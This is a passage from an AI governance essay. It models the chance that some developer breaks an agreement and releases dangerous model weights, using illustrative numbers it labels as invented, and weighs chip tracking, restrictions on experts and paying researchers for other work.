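All the numbers in the next table are invented. Nobody has measured $h$, and the real values of $C$ and $s$ depend on how good a model has to be to count as dangerous.

| Organisations with enough compute | Share with the know-how | Capable developers | $P$ if $h$ = 1% | $P$ if $h$ = 5% | $P$ if $h$ = 20% |
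|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 40 | 75% | 30 | 26% | 79% | over 99% |
| 12 | 75% | 9 | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| 12 | 25% | 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |

Suppose 40 organisations have enough compute, a quarter of them have the know-how, and $h$ is 5%. The chance of a release is then 40%. If know-how spread to three-quarters of them, the chance would rise to 79%. Cutting the number with enough compute from 40 to 12 would then lower it to 37%.

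The chance that each developer breaks the agreement, $h$, matters at least as much as the number of developers. To keep the chance of at least one release, $P$, below 10%, $h$ can be at most about 1% with 10 capable developers and about 0.35% with 30. The risk also grows the longer the agreement has to last. If $h$ is 5% a year, 10 developers have a 92% chance of producing at least one release within five years.

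A developer might break the agreement because it believes that its model is safe, or that the benefits of publishing it outweigh the risks. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act, even if they all mean well.

### How the factors affect each other

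The formula treats compute and know-how as unrelated, but the same organisations tend to have both. This makes chip controls less effective than the table suggests. Suppose 10 of the 40 organisations are capable, and the controls leave only the 12 with the most compute. If capability had nothing to do with compute, about three capable developers would remain, and the chance of a release would fall from 40% to 14%. But nine of the ten might well be among the 12, and then the chance would fall only to 37%.

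Better know-how can also raise $C$, because a training method that halves the compute needed for a dangerous model lets more organisations train one without buying more chips.

Developers differ in how likely they are to break an agreement, so a forecast that gives every developer the average chance will tend to underestimate the chance of a release. Suppose nine of ten developers would never break the agreement and the tenth has a 50% chance of doing so. The average is 5%, and if every developer had that chance, the chance of at least one release would be 40% instead of 50%. For a given average, unequal chances always make at least one release more likely, as long as the developers decide independently.

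A shortage of chips might even make a developer more willing to release its weights, because a company that can't serve many customers gives up less revenue by doing so. Chip controls that left a developer with enough compute to train a model but not enough to sell access to it could therefore raise $h$ while lowering $C$.

Developers also influence one another's decisions to release weights. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, several Chinese laboratories published weights for their own models, and Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. By April 2026, Alibaba and Meta seemed to be moving toward closed models. Imitation could turn one release into several, because the remaining developers may see little point in withholding their weights, but it doesn't change the chance of a first release.

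Shared circumstances make at least one release less likely than the formula gives. If relations between governments are equally likely to be good or bad, and each developer has a 1% chance of breaking the agreement when they are good and a 9% chance when they are bad, the average is again 5%. But with 30 developers, the chance of at least one release is about 60% rather than 79%, because releases tend to cluster when relations are bad. Several Chinese developers, for example, answer to the same government, which could order them all to comply or encourage them all to publish.

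These corrections work in opposite directions, and nobody has the data to tell which is largest. The formula is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but its percentages aren't predictions.

### Tracking chips

If compute is the binding limit, the obvious policy is to track chips, whose ownership is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

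In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose very strict limits on AI training and hardware. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility.

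These limits are far stricter than needed to stop frontier releases. DeepSeek's R1 took four times as much compute as the ban would allow, so the ban would stop developers from repeating work almost two years old. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and partly because better methods will make each operation more useful.

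They also estimate how quickly other developers would replace the ones that stopped. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement between the current leaders would therefore delay development only until others caught up, so other countries would have to join before then.

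It is uncertain whether such monitoring would work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that governments have dealt with comparable problems in nuclear arms control, but that AI monitoring needs substantial preparation. It argues that governments would have to develop ways to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets, and that they should start with an incomplete system they can extend quickly if the political will appears. Some restricted chips already seem to get past existing controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. It also describes a push in Congress for tighter export rules.

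Chip tracking affects liberty too. Many university departments and small companies own chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, and under the strict proposal they would have to let inspectors into their computer rooms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and could leak sensitive information.

### Restricting or employing experts

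If know-how is the binding limit, governments might try to control who has it. Scher and colleagues propose banning some research as well as large training runs, and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers securing the leading laboratories' algorithms and data, and cites the American "born secret" doctrine. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

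The number of people to control may be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They also cite David Luan, a former OpenAI executive, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget.

Even so, a restriction would have to stop nearly all of them from helping newcomers. If Hugging Face is right that two or three experienced people could pre-train a strong model, 150 people are enough for at least 50 teams. If 1% of the 5,000 ignored the rules, another 50 people could help. New experts also keep appearing, because researchers can learn by running experiments on any large enough cluster. Chip tracking would slow this learning by limiting experiments, but restrictions on people wouldn't reduce the number of chips.

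Restricting know-how raises more serious objections about liberty than restricting chips. A government would have to stop people from changing jobs, travelling, publishing or discussing ideas they had thought of themselves. China imposes one such restriction by requiring leading AI staff to get approval for travel, but democracies would face strong legal resistance. In 1979 the United States obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

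Secrecy rules would also make it harder to learn about dangers. Inspectors who rely on interviews and whistleblowers need researchers to talk freely. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers suggests that people quickly stop talking when they fear for their jobs.

Paying experts to do other work avoids most of these objections, and it has been tried before. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. No mass exodus to hostile states followed, but it is hard to say how much the payments helped, since many scientists might have stayed anyway.

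Some evidence suggests that the payments helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The grants may have changed their minds, or the scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects at home.

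The programmes also struggled to find the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed projects in a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid by those projects had never claimed any experience with weapons. A programme for AI experts would have the same difficulty, because good training engineers may publish little.

It would also be much more expensive. Soviet weapons scientists were cheap to employ because their salaries had collapsed. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $350,000 each, about what a junior researcher earns at OpenAI or Anthropic, would cost $1.75 billion a year. Governments could afford that, but the salary wouldn't tempt the people to whom Meta offered hundreds of millions of dollars. A programme might work better for experts who have left a leading laboratory and have few legitimate offers, if such experts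 exist.

AI agents could make any policy aimed at people obsolete by giving newcomers the same skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore also considers limits on AI systems that can do AI research. For example, an agreement could cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Developers earn much of their money from coding models, so they would probably resist such limits fiercely. If a model that can do AI research spread anyway, a newcomer would still need unmonitored chips to run it, so governments that wanted to control know-how would have to track chips as well.
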